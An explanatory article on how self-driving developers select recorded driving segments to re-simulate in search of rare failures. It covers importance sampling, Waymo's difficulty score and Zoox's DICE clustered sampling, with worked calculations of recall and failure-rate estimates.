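# Finding rare failures in recorded autonomous driving: choosing which segments to simulate and measuring how many failures are found

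## Why failures have to be searched for in recorded driving

Developers of self-driving vehicles keep recordings of the traffic their vehicles have encountered. Before they release a new version of the driving software, they simulate it on some of these recordings to see where it would crash or nearly crash. The archives hold too much driving to simulate in full for every new version, and the software would do nothing wrong in nearly all of it. Developers therefore need a way to pick the short stretches worth simulating and a way to tell how many of the failures in the archive they have found.

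Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In an earlier safety update, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week.

### From a logged drive to a failing segment

A driving log records the vehicle's own motion, the positions and speeds of other road users, the state of traffic signals and a map of the lanes. Engineers cut it into run segments, short stretches from which a simulator can start. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) splits more than 14,000 hours of Waymo's driving into over 5 million 10-second segments. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), also from Waymo, gives 30 seconds as an example length.

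At the first moment of a segment, the simulator restores the recorded scene and gives the new software control of the car that made the recording. From then on, the simulated drive can differ from the recorded one. Engineers mostly use this re-simulation to test the planner, the component that decides the car's path and speed. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) gives the example of a car that yielded on the road, where a simulation can show whether it could safely have driven on. Other vehicles are a weak point when they only repeat their recorded paths, because they do not brake for a car that now behaves differently. *AETHER* (2026), a study of a simulation testbed, found that most collisions under such replay were not the planner's fault.

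Engineers decide whether a segment failed by computing a score from the simulated drive and comparing it with a fixed threshold. In Sinha and colleagues' notation, segment x fails when its score f(x) is less than or equal to the threshold γ. Their score is based on the shortest time to collision during the drive, where time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current motion. They set γ at 0.43 seconds, which made 1% of their segments fail.

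The failure rate, p, is the share of all N segments that fail, so the number of failing segments is pN. Both figures depend on what the engineers count as a failure. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the robotaxi company Zoox, counts only simulated collisions. Bronstein and colleagues also count near-misses, but leave out events that other road users caused. A looser definition adds failing segments, which can change the recall of the same search. Whether a segment fails also depends on the software version, because one version may crash where another passes.

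### The development loop

Sinha and colleagues describe testing as a cycle. Engineers simulate the latest planner on a varied set of segments, and some of the simulations end in failures caused by the planner. The engineers estimate the failure rate from all the results, then study the failures to work out what went wrong and change the software. The improved planner goes into service, and the cycle starts again.

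Waymo describes a similar process that begins with driving on the road. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), an automated evaluation system called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the software on them, and tests the result in simulation before a final safety check. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before safety-relevant software updates. Waymo automates the evaluation because there is so much driving to review. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles, which leaves engineers free for the most complex cases.

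Sinha and colleagues point out that as the planner improves, the remaining safety problems become rarer and harder to find, and developers can't fix a failure until they find it. An update can also break something that worked before, so a segment that the last version passed may need testing again.

Failures are rare in ordinary driving. Bronstein and colleagues examined a random subset of their data and found that about half the scenes had no moving road user except the self-driving car. Another quarter had other traffic, but not necessarily close enough to affect the car. Farid and colleagues re-simulated every segment in a set of 800,000, about 50,000 miles of recorded driving, and found 1,300 collisions, or one per 615 segments.

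### What random testing finds, and what it costs

Three measures describe how well a search has done. Precision is the share of the selected segments that fail. Segment recall is the share of all failing segments that the search has found. A failure mode is a kind of failure with a common cause or pattern, and mode recall is the share of all failure modes for which the search has found at least one example.

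The number of failing segments and the number of failure modes can differ widely. TTNews reports that Waymo cars in Austin failed on several occasions to stop for parked school buses, and that Waymo filed a voluntary software recall. If those incidents had one cause, a search that found them all would have returned many failing segments but only one failure mode.

Testing a random share of the segments finds, on average, the same share of the failures. In the Zoox set, a random 5% is 40,000 segments, which would contain about 65 of the 1,300 collisions. In their experiment, Sinha and colleagues found 4.8% of the failures with random draws equal in number to 5% of the segments. A smaller test of 1,000 random segments from the Zoox set would contain 1.6 collisions on average, and about one in five such tests would contain none.

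Failures are even harder to find in mature commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system in simulated merges and cut-ins. Random simulation produced no collisions, while two guided search methods did. Those methods searched over simulated noise rather than choosing among recordings, so the result is evidence that random testing can miss failures, but it doesn't measure how well selecting recordings works.

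Farid and colleagues illustrate the expense of simulation with a hypothetical developer who wants to show that the software violates a safety limit no more than once in M miles. To be confident of this, the developer simulates ten times that distance. At 35 miles per hour this takes 10M/35 hours, and a cloud machine that runs one simulation in real time rents for $1.624 an hour. For M = 50,000, they estimate a cost of roughly $93,000 for each code change.

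The stated inputs give 500,000 miles, about 14,300 hours and roughly $23,000 for each geofence (the bounded area in which a fleet may operate), which does not match that total. The published formula, $1.858 times M, is four times the $0.464 times M that follows from the inputs, so the total appears to assume four geofences, although the example does not specify a number. The estimate also leaves out several factors that would raise or lower the cost, including simulators that run faster than real time and the expense of moving data. The test would not be very precise either, since software exactly at the limit would produce ten violations on average, with a standard deviation of about three.

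At the same speed and price, one pass over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would cost about $12.6 million, and the next software version would need another pass.

### Importance sampling

The obvious remedy is to test suspicious segments more often than the rest. This raises the yield but spoils the sample as a measure of the failure rate, since failures are now over-represented in it. Importance sampling corrects for this with weights. Let q(x) be the probability that a single draw picks segment x. After n draws, the estimate of the failure rate is

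estimated p = (1/n) × the sum over all draws of [1 if the segment fails, 0 if not] × (1/N) / q(x)

The numerator 1/N is the probability of picking x in a uniform random draw, so a segment that the sampler picks five times as often as that gets a weight of one fifth. The estimate is right on average because q(x) cancels. The sampler picks each failing segment with probability q(x), and the segment then contributes (1/N)/q(x), so its average contribution is 1/N. The pN failing segments together contribute p on average. This holds only if q(x) is above zero for every failing segment. Nobody knows beforehand which segments will fail, so in practice every segment must have some chance of selection.

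Suppose that 10 of 1,000 segments fail, and that an indicator that takes little compute flags 100 segments, including 8 of the 10 that fail. A tester makes 100 draws, half of them from the flagged segments.

| | Flagged group | All other segments |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 100 | 900 |
| Failing segments | 8 | 2 |
| Draws | 50 | 50 |
| q(x) for each segment | 0.5/100 = 0.005 | 0.5/900 ≈ 0.00056 |
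| Weight, (1/1,000)/q(x) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Expected failing draws | 4 | 0.11 |
| Expected failing draws × weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The weighted total is 1.0, and dividing it by the 100 draws gives 1%, the true failure rate. Without the weights, the tester would have reported about 4.1%. Uniform sampling would have given one failing draw on average instead of four, though those four include slightly more than three different segments because the same segment can be drawn twice. The weighted estimate also varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points compared with 1.0 for uniform sampling.

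Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two failures outside the flagged group. In about nine runs out of ten, the tester draws neither of them, and the estimate averages 0.8%. In the other one in ten, a single failing draw with weight 1.8 raises the estimate to around 2.6%. The average over many runs is correct, but a developer has only one run and could not tell from a typical one that the indicator had missed something. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes the more general point that the standard estimates are unbiased, but confidence in them is hard to quantify with few simulations.

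### Estimating the rate and discovering failures

A developer may want to know how often the software fails, or may want examples of failures to repair. These two aims call for different samples.

Uniform random sampling works fairly well for the first aim. A random 40,000 of Zoox's 800,000 segments would estimate the collision rate with a standard error of about 12%, which may be enough to notice a large change between software versions. But simulating only those segments would miss 95% of the collisions.

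In the example of 1,000 segments, a tester who only wants to find failures would simulate each of the 100 flagged segments once and find all 8 failures among them, a segment recall of 80%. This tester could not estimate the failure rate, because the other 900 segments had no chance of being selected and no weighting can correct for that. The 2 failures among those 900 would stay hidden, however good the indicator looks on the flagged segments. Farid and colleagues raise this objection to simulating only the segments with the highest predicted difficulty. That scheme found the most collisions in their comparison, but it offers no clear way to estimate the total rate without historical data.

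Importance sampling falls between the two, but Sinha and colleagues warn that samplers which rely heavily on known failure modes do badly at finding new ones. The weights can keep the estimate unbiased even when most of the failures drawn are further examples of problems that engineers are already fixing.

Software engineers drew the same distinction long before self-driving cars. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) separate debug testing, which looks for defects to fix, from acceptance testing, which measures whether a product is good enough to release. They also show that targeted tests are not always better than random ones, even for debugging. In their simplest model, the software has one defect, which a random test triggers with probability p and which is removed completely once found. After t random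 tests, the expected failure rate is p(1 − p)^t. If each targeted test triggers the defect with probability d, the expected rate is p(1 − d)^t, which is lower only when d is greater than p. With p at 0.1% and 1,000 tests, random testing leaves 37% of the original risk on average, and targeted testing with d at 0.5% leaves less than 1%.

A plausible scheme can still push d below p. Suppose a tester sorts driving into 20 categories and gives each 5% of the tests, and the defect appears in only one category. If that category makes up 1% of real driving, the scheme tests it five times as often as random sampling would, but if it makes up 30%, the scheme tests it only a sixth as often. The model makes both kinds of testing look better than they are because it leaves out repairs that break something else. Sinha and colleagues describe such regressions.

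Failures also differ in how much they matter on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM systems, which found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds many such faults may improve safety less than one that finds a single common fault. Using recorded driving reduces this risk somewhat, because common situations fill more of the recorded segments than rare ones do. Sinha and colleagues therefore look for failures that are likely in ordinary driving and also unlike those already found, since work on the known kinds has usually begun.

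## Waymo's score for how difficult a recorded segment is

Importance sampling needs an indicator that identifies likely failures without simulating them. In 2022, Bronstein and colleagues built an early one for Waymo's archive to help choose training data. Their model gives each recorded segment a difficulty score, which predicts whether the segment would end in a collision or near-miss if Waymo re-simulated it. Waymo researchers later used a similar score in testing, and Farid and colleagues trained one at Zoox to predict collisions.

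### From a recorded segment to a score

The process starts with two top-down images of each segment, which show the road layout, the positions of other road users and the motion of the self-driving car. A convolutional neural network turns these images into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the segment. The list has 512 numbers in the version that Sinha and colleagues describe.

To train this network, the researchers give it pairs of images, some from the same segment and some from different ones, and adjust it until the embeddings show which pairs come from the same segment. This needs no human labeling, because the log already records which segment each image came from, so it suits an archive with millions of segments but only a few thousand known failures. The network has to learn what distinguishes one traffic scene from another, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings.

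A second, much smaller network takes the embedding and outputs a score s between 0 and 1. It learns from labelled examples, where the label y is 1 for a collision or near-miss attributable to the planner and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

loss = −[y × log(s) + (1 − y) × log(1 − s)]

The loss is large when the network gives a low score to a segment that failed, or a high score to one that passed.

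The labels required no new simulation because Bronstein and colleagues reused results from Waymo's earlier simulations of many development versions of its planner. They had 5,600 positive examples and kept 80,000 negative ones, a small sample of the uneventful simulations. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model and adds that the labels were human judgements. Using many versions helps because a flaw peculiar to one version supplies only some of the positives, so training favours learning what the failures of different versions have in common.

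### Why the score is not a probability

About 6.5% of the training examples are failures, a far larger share than in ordinary driving. The network therefore gives scores that are much too high to read as probabilities. If the researchers kept a random fraction r of the negatives, the odds of failure would be overstated by a factor of 1/r, and the corrected odds would be

corrected odds = r × s / (1 − s)

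If the true failure rate were one in 615, the collision rate in Zoox's data, r would be about 1/43. A segment with a score of 0.5 would then have a 2.3% chance of failing, and one with a score of 0.9 about a 17% chance. Even a corrected score would reflect the failure rate of the mix of old planner versions that the labels came from, and the version now under test may fail more or less often.

So a developer can't add up the scores to estimate how many segments will fail, or use them to simulate only the segments with more than a 10% chance of a collision. The ranking is still usable, because the correction changes the scores but not their order. Importance sampling also still works, because the tester knows the probability of picking each segment even if the score used to set that probability is badly scaled.

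### Transfer to planners the model had not seen

A score learned from old planners is useful only if it also predicts the failures of new ones. Bronstein and colleagues tested this on a planner that had learned to drive by imitating humans and had supplied none of the labels used to train the score. They sorted segments into ten equal groups by score and simulated the planner on them. The planner collided, failed to follow its route and left the road more often in the groups with higher scores.

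Lu and colleagues provide a harder test because their planners differ more from one another. They used 10-second segments from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and counted a failure whenever the car hit another object or left the road. Two planners imitated human drivers, one by copying them directly (behaviour cloning) and the other by training in simulation until its driving resembled theirs (MGAIL). The third learned by trial and error from a reward for keeping clear of vehicles and road edges (reinforcement learning). The fourth combined behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning. The table gives failure rates for the versions trained on all the data.

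| Planner | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Implied share of all failures in the hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 9.74% | 6.72% | 5.14% | 4.35% | 15% |
| MGAIL | 7.28% | 4.22% | 3.40% | 2.48% | 17% |
| Combined | 3.72% | 2.88% | 2.64% | 3.35% | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.29% | 4.64% | 4.12% | 6.66% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates by dividing the failure rate in the hardest 10% of segments by the rate in the full test set, then multiplying by 10%. Random choice would find 10% of the failures. Choosing by the score finds about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many for the imitation planners, but fewer than random choice for the other two. The calculation is approximate because Lu and colleagues took the ranked segments and the full test set from different periods.

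The reinforcement-learning planner does fail more often as the score rises within the harder half. Its average failure rate is high because of the easier half, where the same arithmetic gives a rate of about 9%. One likely reason is that this planner drove too slowly, covering only 78% of the human drivers' distance. The replayed vehicles in these simulations will run into a car that lags behind. Lu and colleagues show a case in which the planner slows down at an intersection and is hit from behind. Such collisions can happen in traffic that any of Waymo's own planners would have handled easily.

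Sinha and colleagues later tested sampling by a difficulty score alone as a baseline. This found 5.1% of the failures, compared with 4.8% for random sampling.

### Choosing training data

Bronstein and colleagues evaluated the score mainly by its effect on training. They first found that a planner trained on 10% of the data performed as well as one trained on all of it, so most of the data added little. When they prioritized difficult segments in a training set of the same size, they reduced collisions by 15% and improved route-following by 14% compared with training on all the data.

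Training too heavily on difficult segments made the planner worse on easy ones, and the results of Lu and colleagues also show this effect. When they trained MGAIL on the hardest 10% of segments, it failed on 2.45% of the full test set, almost the same as with all the data. With only the hardest 1%, it failed on 3.79%, and it did no better on the hardest test segments than before. Some of the increase in failures may come from having a tenth as much training data, but the planner evidently also learned something useful from the easy segments.

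### Does difficulty belong to the segment?

Bronstein and colleagues describe the score as a measure of a segment's inherent difficulty. This assumes that some segments are hard for any planner. Experiments on nuPlan, a public collection of 1,300 hours of recorded driving with its own simulator, can test this assumption.

In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a hard test set from the failures of a single planner. They ran PDM-Closed, which drives by hand-written rules, on 100 segments from each of 14 types of situation and kept the 20 lowest-scoring segments of each type. They also made a second set by choosing 20 segments at random from each type. If the segments in the hard set were hard only for PDM-Closed, other planners would do about as well on them as on the random set.

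The hard set lowers some planners' scores more than others. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran eight planners on the hard set and the comparison set, using simulated traffic trained to react like human drivers. On a scale of 0 to 100, six of the planners scored 10 to 15 points lower on the hard set, while PDM-Closed and a close variant scored 23 points lower. This suggests that a good part of the difficulty was common to all the planners and a further part was specific to PDM-Closed and its variant. Some of that extra loss was bound to appear, since Cheng and colleagues had selected the segments for PDM-Closed's low scores.

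Changing the simulated traffic also changed which planner scored higher on the same hard set of recorded segments. With nuPlan's simpler rule-based traffic, PDM-Closed scored 75 and PlanTF, an imitation planner, scored 60. With the learned traffic, PlanTF scored 73 and PDM-Closed scored 67.

A low score can also come from a fault in the simulation. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, used PDM-Closed to search a nuPlan test set for challenging segments and examined the 51 on which it scored below 60%. They found:

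| Cause of the low score | Segments |
|---|---|
| Car started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| Object appeared suddenly | 7 |
| Simulated drivers behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light | 8 |
| Basic planner failure, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a pedestrian who only repeated the recorded path | 6 |
| Collision in a merge with a driver who could not react to the next lane | 4 |

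The simulator alone caused 28 of the 51 and contributed to another 10. The remaining 13 were elementary mistakes in situations that Hallgarten and colleagues did not consider challenging. A difficulty model trained on such unchecked results would have learned mostly to predict problems caused by the simulator. Waymo's labels should be better because they count only events attributable to the planner, but their accuracy depends on judging correctly who was at fault.

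*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested planners on 44 types of scenario in CARLA, a simulator with artificial roads, and found that broadly the same types were hard for different planners. Most did well on highway cut-ins and poorly around accidents, roadworks and junctions without signals. Each type had only five routes, so one more failure lowers a success rate by 20 percentage points, and the similarity between planners is clearer in the overall pattern than for any single type.

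*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the planner CaRL scored 100 at pulling out of a parking space and 18 at turning left at a traffic light, while Diffusion-Planner scored 1.5 at the first and 100 at the second. No single ranking of these two situations by difficulty can be right for both planners.

One could reserve "inherently difficult" for segments in which no planner could have avoided the collision. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) sorted simulated failures by checking whether a change to the planner, or a different manoeuvre, would have prevented them. With varied simulated traffic, 15 of 153 failures in a right-turn scene and 80 of 235 in a crossing scene were unavoidable. Most failures therefore depended on the software. The unavoidable ones are the least useful to an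 engineer looking for something to fix.

The assumption is safer for Waymo's purpose than these comparisons may make it seem, because successive versions of one company's planner have much more in common than the planners in an academic benchmark. Past failures should therefore be a fair guide to where the next version will struggle. They are least reliable where the software has changed most, because a segment keeps its old score even after engineers have fixed the failure there or a new version has introduced one.

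### Failures the labels leave out

A model trained on past failures can recognise a new kind of failure only if it happens in a scene that resembles an old one. If a failure mode accounts for one in 10,000 failures in past simulations, a training set with 5,600 positives would contain 0.56 examples of it on average, with a 57% chance of containing none. Similar scenes in which the planner happened to pass could still be among the 80,000 negatives, and would train the model to give such segments low scores.

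Retraining can make this worse. If engineers simulate only high-scoring segments, every new failure they find comes from the kinds of scene the model already scores highly. The next model is trained on those failures and scores the same kinds of scene even higher. Simulating some segments at random could add failures from low-scoring segments to the training data, although slowly.

Segments can also be scored without failure labels. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) trains a model to predict how a traffic scene will develop and scores a segment by how far the prediction is from what happened. The model predicts a compact summary of the scene, computed from the position, speed, heading and type of each road user. On nuPlan, the scores correlate with the dataset's own tags for types of situation, but a tag is much weaker evidence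 than a failed simulation. The scores do not depend on what earlier planners got wrong, so they also contain no information about which unusual scenes a planner would fail in.

Difficulty scores like Waymo's also ignore severity, a limitation that Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge. A near-miss, a scraped door and a high-speed crash all get the same positive label, so the model may rank a likely scrape above a less likely but fatal collision. The single score also combines kinds of failure that an engineer would treat as different problems, because the labels don't separate them. Lu and colleagues classified failures on difficult segments and counted 40 for each of two planners. Of MGAIL's 40, 16 were minor side collisions and none came from straying into another lane. The combined planner had 8 minor side collisions and 7 failures from straying into another lane. In 15 other cases, a replayed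 vehicle hit the combined planner's car after the car had left its recorded path.

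## Zoox's sampling of 800,000 recorded scenarios

Farid and colleagues at Zoox grouped recorded segments, which they call scenarios, into clusters of similar ones and sampled from every cluster, taking more from those with high difficulty scores. They wanted to use the scores while still testing every kind of driving, because choosing by score alone keeps selecting the kinds of scene in which earlier software failed. To compare this method with other ways of choosing, they re-simulated an entire test set of 800,000 segments.

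### One network for similarity and difficulty

The clusters and scores come from a masked autoencoder, a neural network that learns by filling in missing parts of its input. The input describes the Zoox car's motion, the other road users, the traffic signals and the road. In training, the researchers hide parts of this description and the network reconstructs the scene. They adjust the network to reduce its errors, giving equal weight to errors in each of the four kinds of information. Nobody has to label the data, because the full recording contains the hidden parts.

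To fill in the car's missing motion, the network has to account for things like a red light or a pedestrian stepping off the curb. Its internal numbers therefore reflect the kind of situation, and similar situations tend to get similar numbers. The network has 34 million adjustable parameters and was trained on 14 million ten-second snippets, about 39,000 hours of driving. Training took about 13 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

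For the embedding, Farid and colleagues take the part of the network's output that describes the Zoox car and average it over the whole segment, which gives 64 numbers. They leave out the parts that describe other road users and the road. They reason that the network can't reconstruct the car's motion without using its surroundings, so the 64 numbers already include the important features of both the motion and the surroundings.

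A small classifier then takes the same output, before it is averaged, and gives each segment a difficulty score between 0 and 1. Farid and colleagues trained the classifier on 80,000 snippets, half of which had ended in a simulated collision. They left the large network unchanged during this training, so running it once on a segment produces both the embedding and the classifier's input.

Like Waymo's earlier score, these scores are too high to read as probabilities because collisions were overrepresented in the training set. If the training examples otherwise resembled the test set, where one segment in 615 led to a collision, a score of 0.5 would mean a collision risk of about 0.16%, and a score of 0.9 a risk of about 1.4%. At one collision per 615 segments, Zoox would have needed to simulate about 25 million segments to collect 40,000 collisions, so the labels probably came from a large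 stock of earlier simulations.

### Three ways to choose segments

The simplest way to use the clusters is to sample them uniformly. The tester groups the embeddings into M clusters, picks a cluster at random with equal probability, and adds a random segment from it that is not yet in the sample, repeating until the simulation budget runs out. Each cluster gets about the same number of tests regardless of size, so a segment in a cluster of 1,000 is ten times as likely to be selected as one in a cluster of 10,000. This shifts tests away from common driving, which appears in the archive as many nearly identical segments.

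Farid and colleagues call their preferred method DICE, for Difficulty-based Importance sampling on Clustered Embeddings. It works as follows:

1. Append each segment's difficulty score to its 64-number embedding, after multiplying the score by a factor that sets how strongly difficulty affects the grouping.
2. Group the resulting lists into M clusters, so that the segments in a cluster are alike in both situation and difficulty.
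3. Give each cluster the weight K0 + the mean difficulty of its segments, where K0 is a constant.
4. Pick a cluster with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
5. Pick a random unused segment from that cluster, and repeat from step 4 until the budget runs out.

The constant K0 limits how much the scores affect the choice of cluster. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with K0 = 1 every weight lies between 1 and 2, and the tester is at most twice as likely to pick the hardest cluster as the easiest. With a very large K0, the tester is almost equally likely to pick any cluster. The table compares a hard cluster, with a mean difficulty of 0.9, and an easy one, with a mean of 0.1.

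| K0 | Weight of the hard cluster | Weight of the easy cluster | Draws from the hard cluster for each draw from the easy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 1,000.9 | 1,000.1 | 1.001 |

With K0 = 0, a cluster with a mean score near zero would get almost no draws. Any K0 well above zero prevents this.

DICE also favors difficult segments through the clustering, because a small cluster gets as many draws as a large one of equal weight. This adds to the factor of two, which may seem small when only one segment in 615 fails. Suppose that 800,000 segments form 100 clusters, that one cluster holds 1,000 hard segments with a mean score of 0.9, and that the other clusters have a mean of 0.1. With a budget of 40,000 simulations, plain random sampling would include about 50 of the hard segments, equal draws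 from every cluster would include 400, and DICE with K0 = 1 would include about 690. Most of the gain in this example comes from putting the hard segments in their own small cluster, and the weight then increases the number by less than a factor of two.

The third method ignores the clusters. The tester sorts all the segments by difficulty score and simulates them from the highest score down until the budget runs out. This hardest-first rule is not random, so a segment below the cut-off has no chance of being selected.

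### Collisions found and clusters missed

The test set amounted to almost 100 days of continuous driving, and re-simulating all of it produced the 1,300 collisions. Because they had a result for every segment, Farid and colleagues could calculate the segment recall of any selection by looking up which of its segments had failed.

None of these segments were in the difficulty model's training data. Farid and colleagues intended this to imitate the first test of a new software version, when a developer has no results for it yet. The score carried over to the new segments, but they report only one re-simulation of the set, so we can't tell how much recall would drop after a large change to the software.

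The paper plots the share of collisions found against the share of the set tested. The expected result for random sampling is a straight line, while a perfect ranking would find all 1,300 collisions after testing 0.16% of the set. Hardest-first found the most collisions of the methods compared. The paper shows the recall of hardest-first, DICE and uniform cluster sampling only as curves, without numerical values. Its description of the experiment also omits K0 and the number of clusters. The result is therefore stronger evidence that hardest-first outperforms the other methods than of how many simulations it saves.

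Farid and colleagues formed clusters of segments from the embeddings alone. Hardest-first selected nothing from 8% of these clusters, while DICE drew segments from all of them. The researchers regard this coverage as the main reason to accept finding fewer collisions, because a developer also needs to know that the software has no strange fault in some unusual kind of driving.

The paper doesn't report enough to judge how much the missing 8% matters. It doesn't give the budget for that figure, and the share must shrink as the budget grows, since testing the whole set misses nothing. It also doesn't report how many of the 1,300 collisions fell in the missed clusters. If none did, hardest-first missed no collisions by skipping those clusters on this software version, but it would still overlook a fault that a later version introduced in them.

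Reaching every cluster is also not difficult, since a random 5% of the set would miss a cluster of 100 segments less than 1% of the time. DICE is useful because it combines this coverage with a higher yield of collisions than its developers would expect from testing mostly ordinary driving.

Even then, a few hundred tests can miss a fault. Suppose DICE selects 400 segments from a large cluster in which the previous version never failed. The tester has a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure if an update causes failures in 1% of the cluster's segments, but a 33% chance if it causes them in 0.1%. If hardest-first selected no segments from that cluster, the tester would see none of these failures.

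### Estimating the total from a sample

Farid and colleagues also wanted to estimate the collision rate, so that they could tell whether a change had made the software better or worse. With uniform cluster sampling or DICE, the tester can scale up the results of each cluster separately:

estimated total = sum over all clusters of [collisions found × segments in the cluster / segments tested in the cluster]

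If a tester simulates 500 segments from a cluster of 10,000 and finds 3 collisions, each tested segment represents 20 segments, so the estimate for the cluster is 60 collisions. Dividing the sum of these estimates across all clusters by the number of segments in the archive gives the estimated failure rate. The weights in importance sampling work on the same principle.

The estimate assumes that the tested segments are representative of their cluster. Random selection within the cluster makes this true on average, even if the cluster mixes very different situations, but a single estimate can still be imprecise. With three observed collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the true total runs from about 12 to 175. If the cluster contains five failing segments, 77% of samples will include none of them, and the tester will estimate zero.

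Scaling up does not work when the tester has not chosen segments at random. Suppose that the cluster of 10,000 contains 40 failing segments and that the 500 with the highest scores include 30 of them. Testing those 500 and multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 600, which is fifteen times too high. Scaling up also can't produce an estimate for a cluster if the tester simulates none of its segments.

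Drawing equally from every cluster can also estimate the total less accurately than plain random sampling. Suppose one cluster of uneventful driving contains 400,000 of the 800,000 segments and 300 of the 1,300 failures. With 100 clusters and 40,000 simulations, this cluster gets 400 draws, so each collision found there adds 1,000 to the estimated total. In about three runs out of four, the tester finds no collisions there and estimates zero for the cluster. The standard error is at least 42% of the true total, compared with 12% for a plain random sample of the same size. DICE doesn't correct this, because its weights don't depend on cluster size. To minimize the error, a tester would allocate draws roughly in proportion to each cluster's size times the square root of its failure rate, which would move many more tests back to common driving.

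How serious this problem is at Zoox depends on how evenly the clustering divides the archive. A method that splits ordinary driving into many medium-sized clusters would avoid most of it.

Farid and colleagues object that hardest-first provides no clear way to estimate the total without historical data. This objection applies only if the tester spends the whole budget on the hardest segments. A tester could simulate the hardest 30,000 segments and then a random 10,000 of the remaining 770,000. In an invented example, if the hardest group contained 700 collisions and the random sample 8, the estimate would be 700 + 8 × 77 = 1,316. Its standard error would be about 17%, compared with 12% from 40,000 random tests, but the tester would have 708 collisions to study instead of about 65. The gain depends on how well the score ranks the segments. This scheme would still give rare kinds of driving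 fewer tests than DICE does.

### False collisions and outdated labels

The training labels come from past results of Zoox's own software in its own simulator, so the score depends on both, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest training on a rolling window of recent results, or updating the model continually as new results arrive. A rolling window would gradually remove failures that engineers have already fixed, but collisions accumulate slowly. One complete pass over the test set yields 1,300 collisions, so replacing all 40,000 in the training data would take about 31 passes, during which the software would change again.

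Some simulated collisions could not happen on the road. In *How Zoox uses simulation to ensure its robotaxis are ready* (Wessling, 2023), Qi Hommes, who led system design at the company, describes cases in which the simulator suddenly produces a pedestrian in front of the car. Engineers have to separate these from the realistic failures, work that Hommes called "pretty intense". Zoox had begun to use AI to help. Replayed traffic that can't react to the simulated car also causes false collisions.

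A comparison with real driving suggests that such events may be common. The 1,300 collisions in 50,000 miles amount to one every 38 miles. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) puts Zoox's autonomous driving at around three million miles and reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. If the two totals cover roughly the same driving, that is one collision every 24,000 miles. The simulated rate is more than 600 times higher. The software was different, and the simulated set may have contained harder driving than average, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

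False collisions affect both the score and the recall used to judge it. The classifier learns to recognize scenes where the simulator produces false collisions, and hardest-first then selects more of them. Suppose half of the 1,300 collisions were false, and a method found 90% of the false ones but only 50% of the real ones. Its segment recall would be 70%, which would overstate how well it finds real failures. DICE reduces the effect somewhat by limiting how far high scores can concentrate the tests, but its clusters and weights use the same scores.

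### Why a cluster is not a failure mode

A cluster groups segments by the network's representation of the recorded drive, while a failure mode groups failures by what went wrong in the new simulation. One failure mode can therefore appear in several clusters. For example, software that brakes too late whenever another car cuts in could cause collisions on both highways and slow city streets. A single cluster can also contain several failure modes. In a cluster of cars slowing for an intersection, one collision could come from misjudging a cyclist and another from stopping too abruptly.

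The way Farid and colleagues build the embedding may add to the mismatch. They average over ten seconds, so a half-second swerve contributes only a twentieth of the average. The embedding also describes the drive as recorded, before the new software has made any decision, so two segments that look almost the same in the log may still lead to different mistakes. Farid and colleagues suggest training embeddings specifically for clustering, since theirs come from a model trained to reconstruct scenes.

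DICE's coverage of every cluster is therefore evidence that it tests a wide range of recorded situations, but it does not measure mode recall. Measuring mode recall would require sorting the 1,300 collisions by cause and counting how many causes each method found, and Farid and colleagues report no such count.

### Zoox's later safety case

Farid and colleagues presented their work at the ICRA robotics conference in May 2025, according to *Two Papers at ICRA 2025 in Atlanta* (2025) by ARPG, a University of Colorado robotics group that worked with Zoox on the research. Zoox described its wider approach in August 2026, in an account that CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reprints. As part of that approach, Zoox replays fleet driving through its latest software and uses machine learning to favor rare and safety-critical events. This has the same purpose as DICE, but Zoox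 doesn't name its sampling method in the account, so it is unclear whether the company uses DICE for releases.

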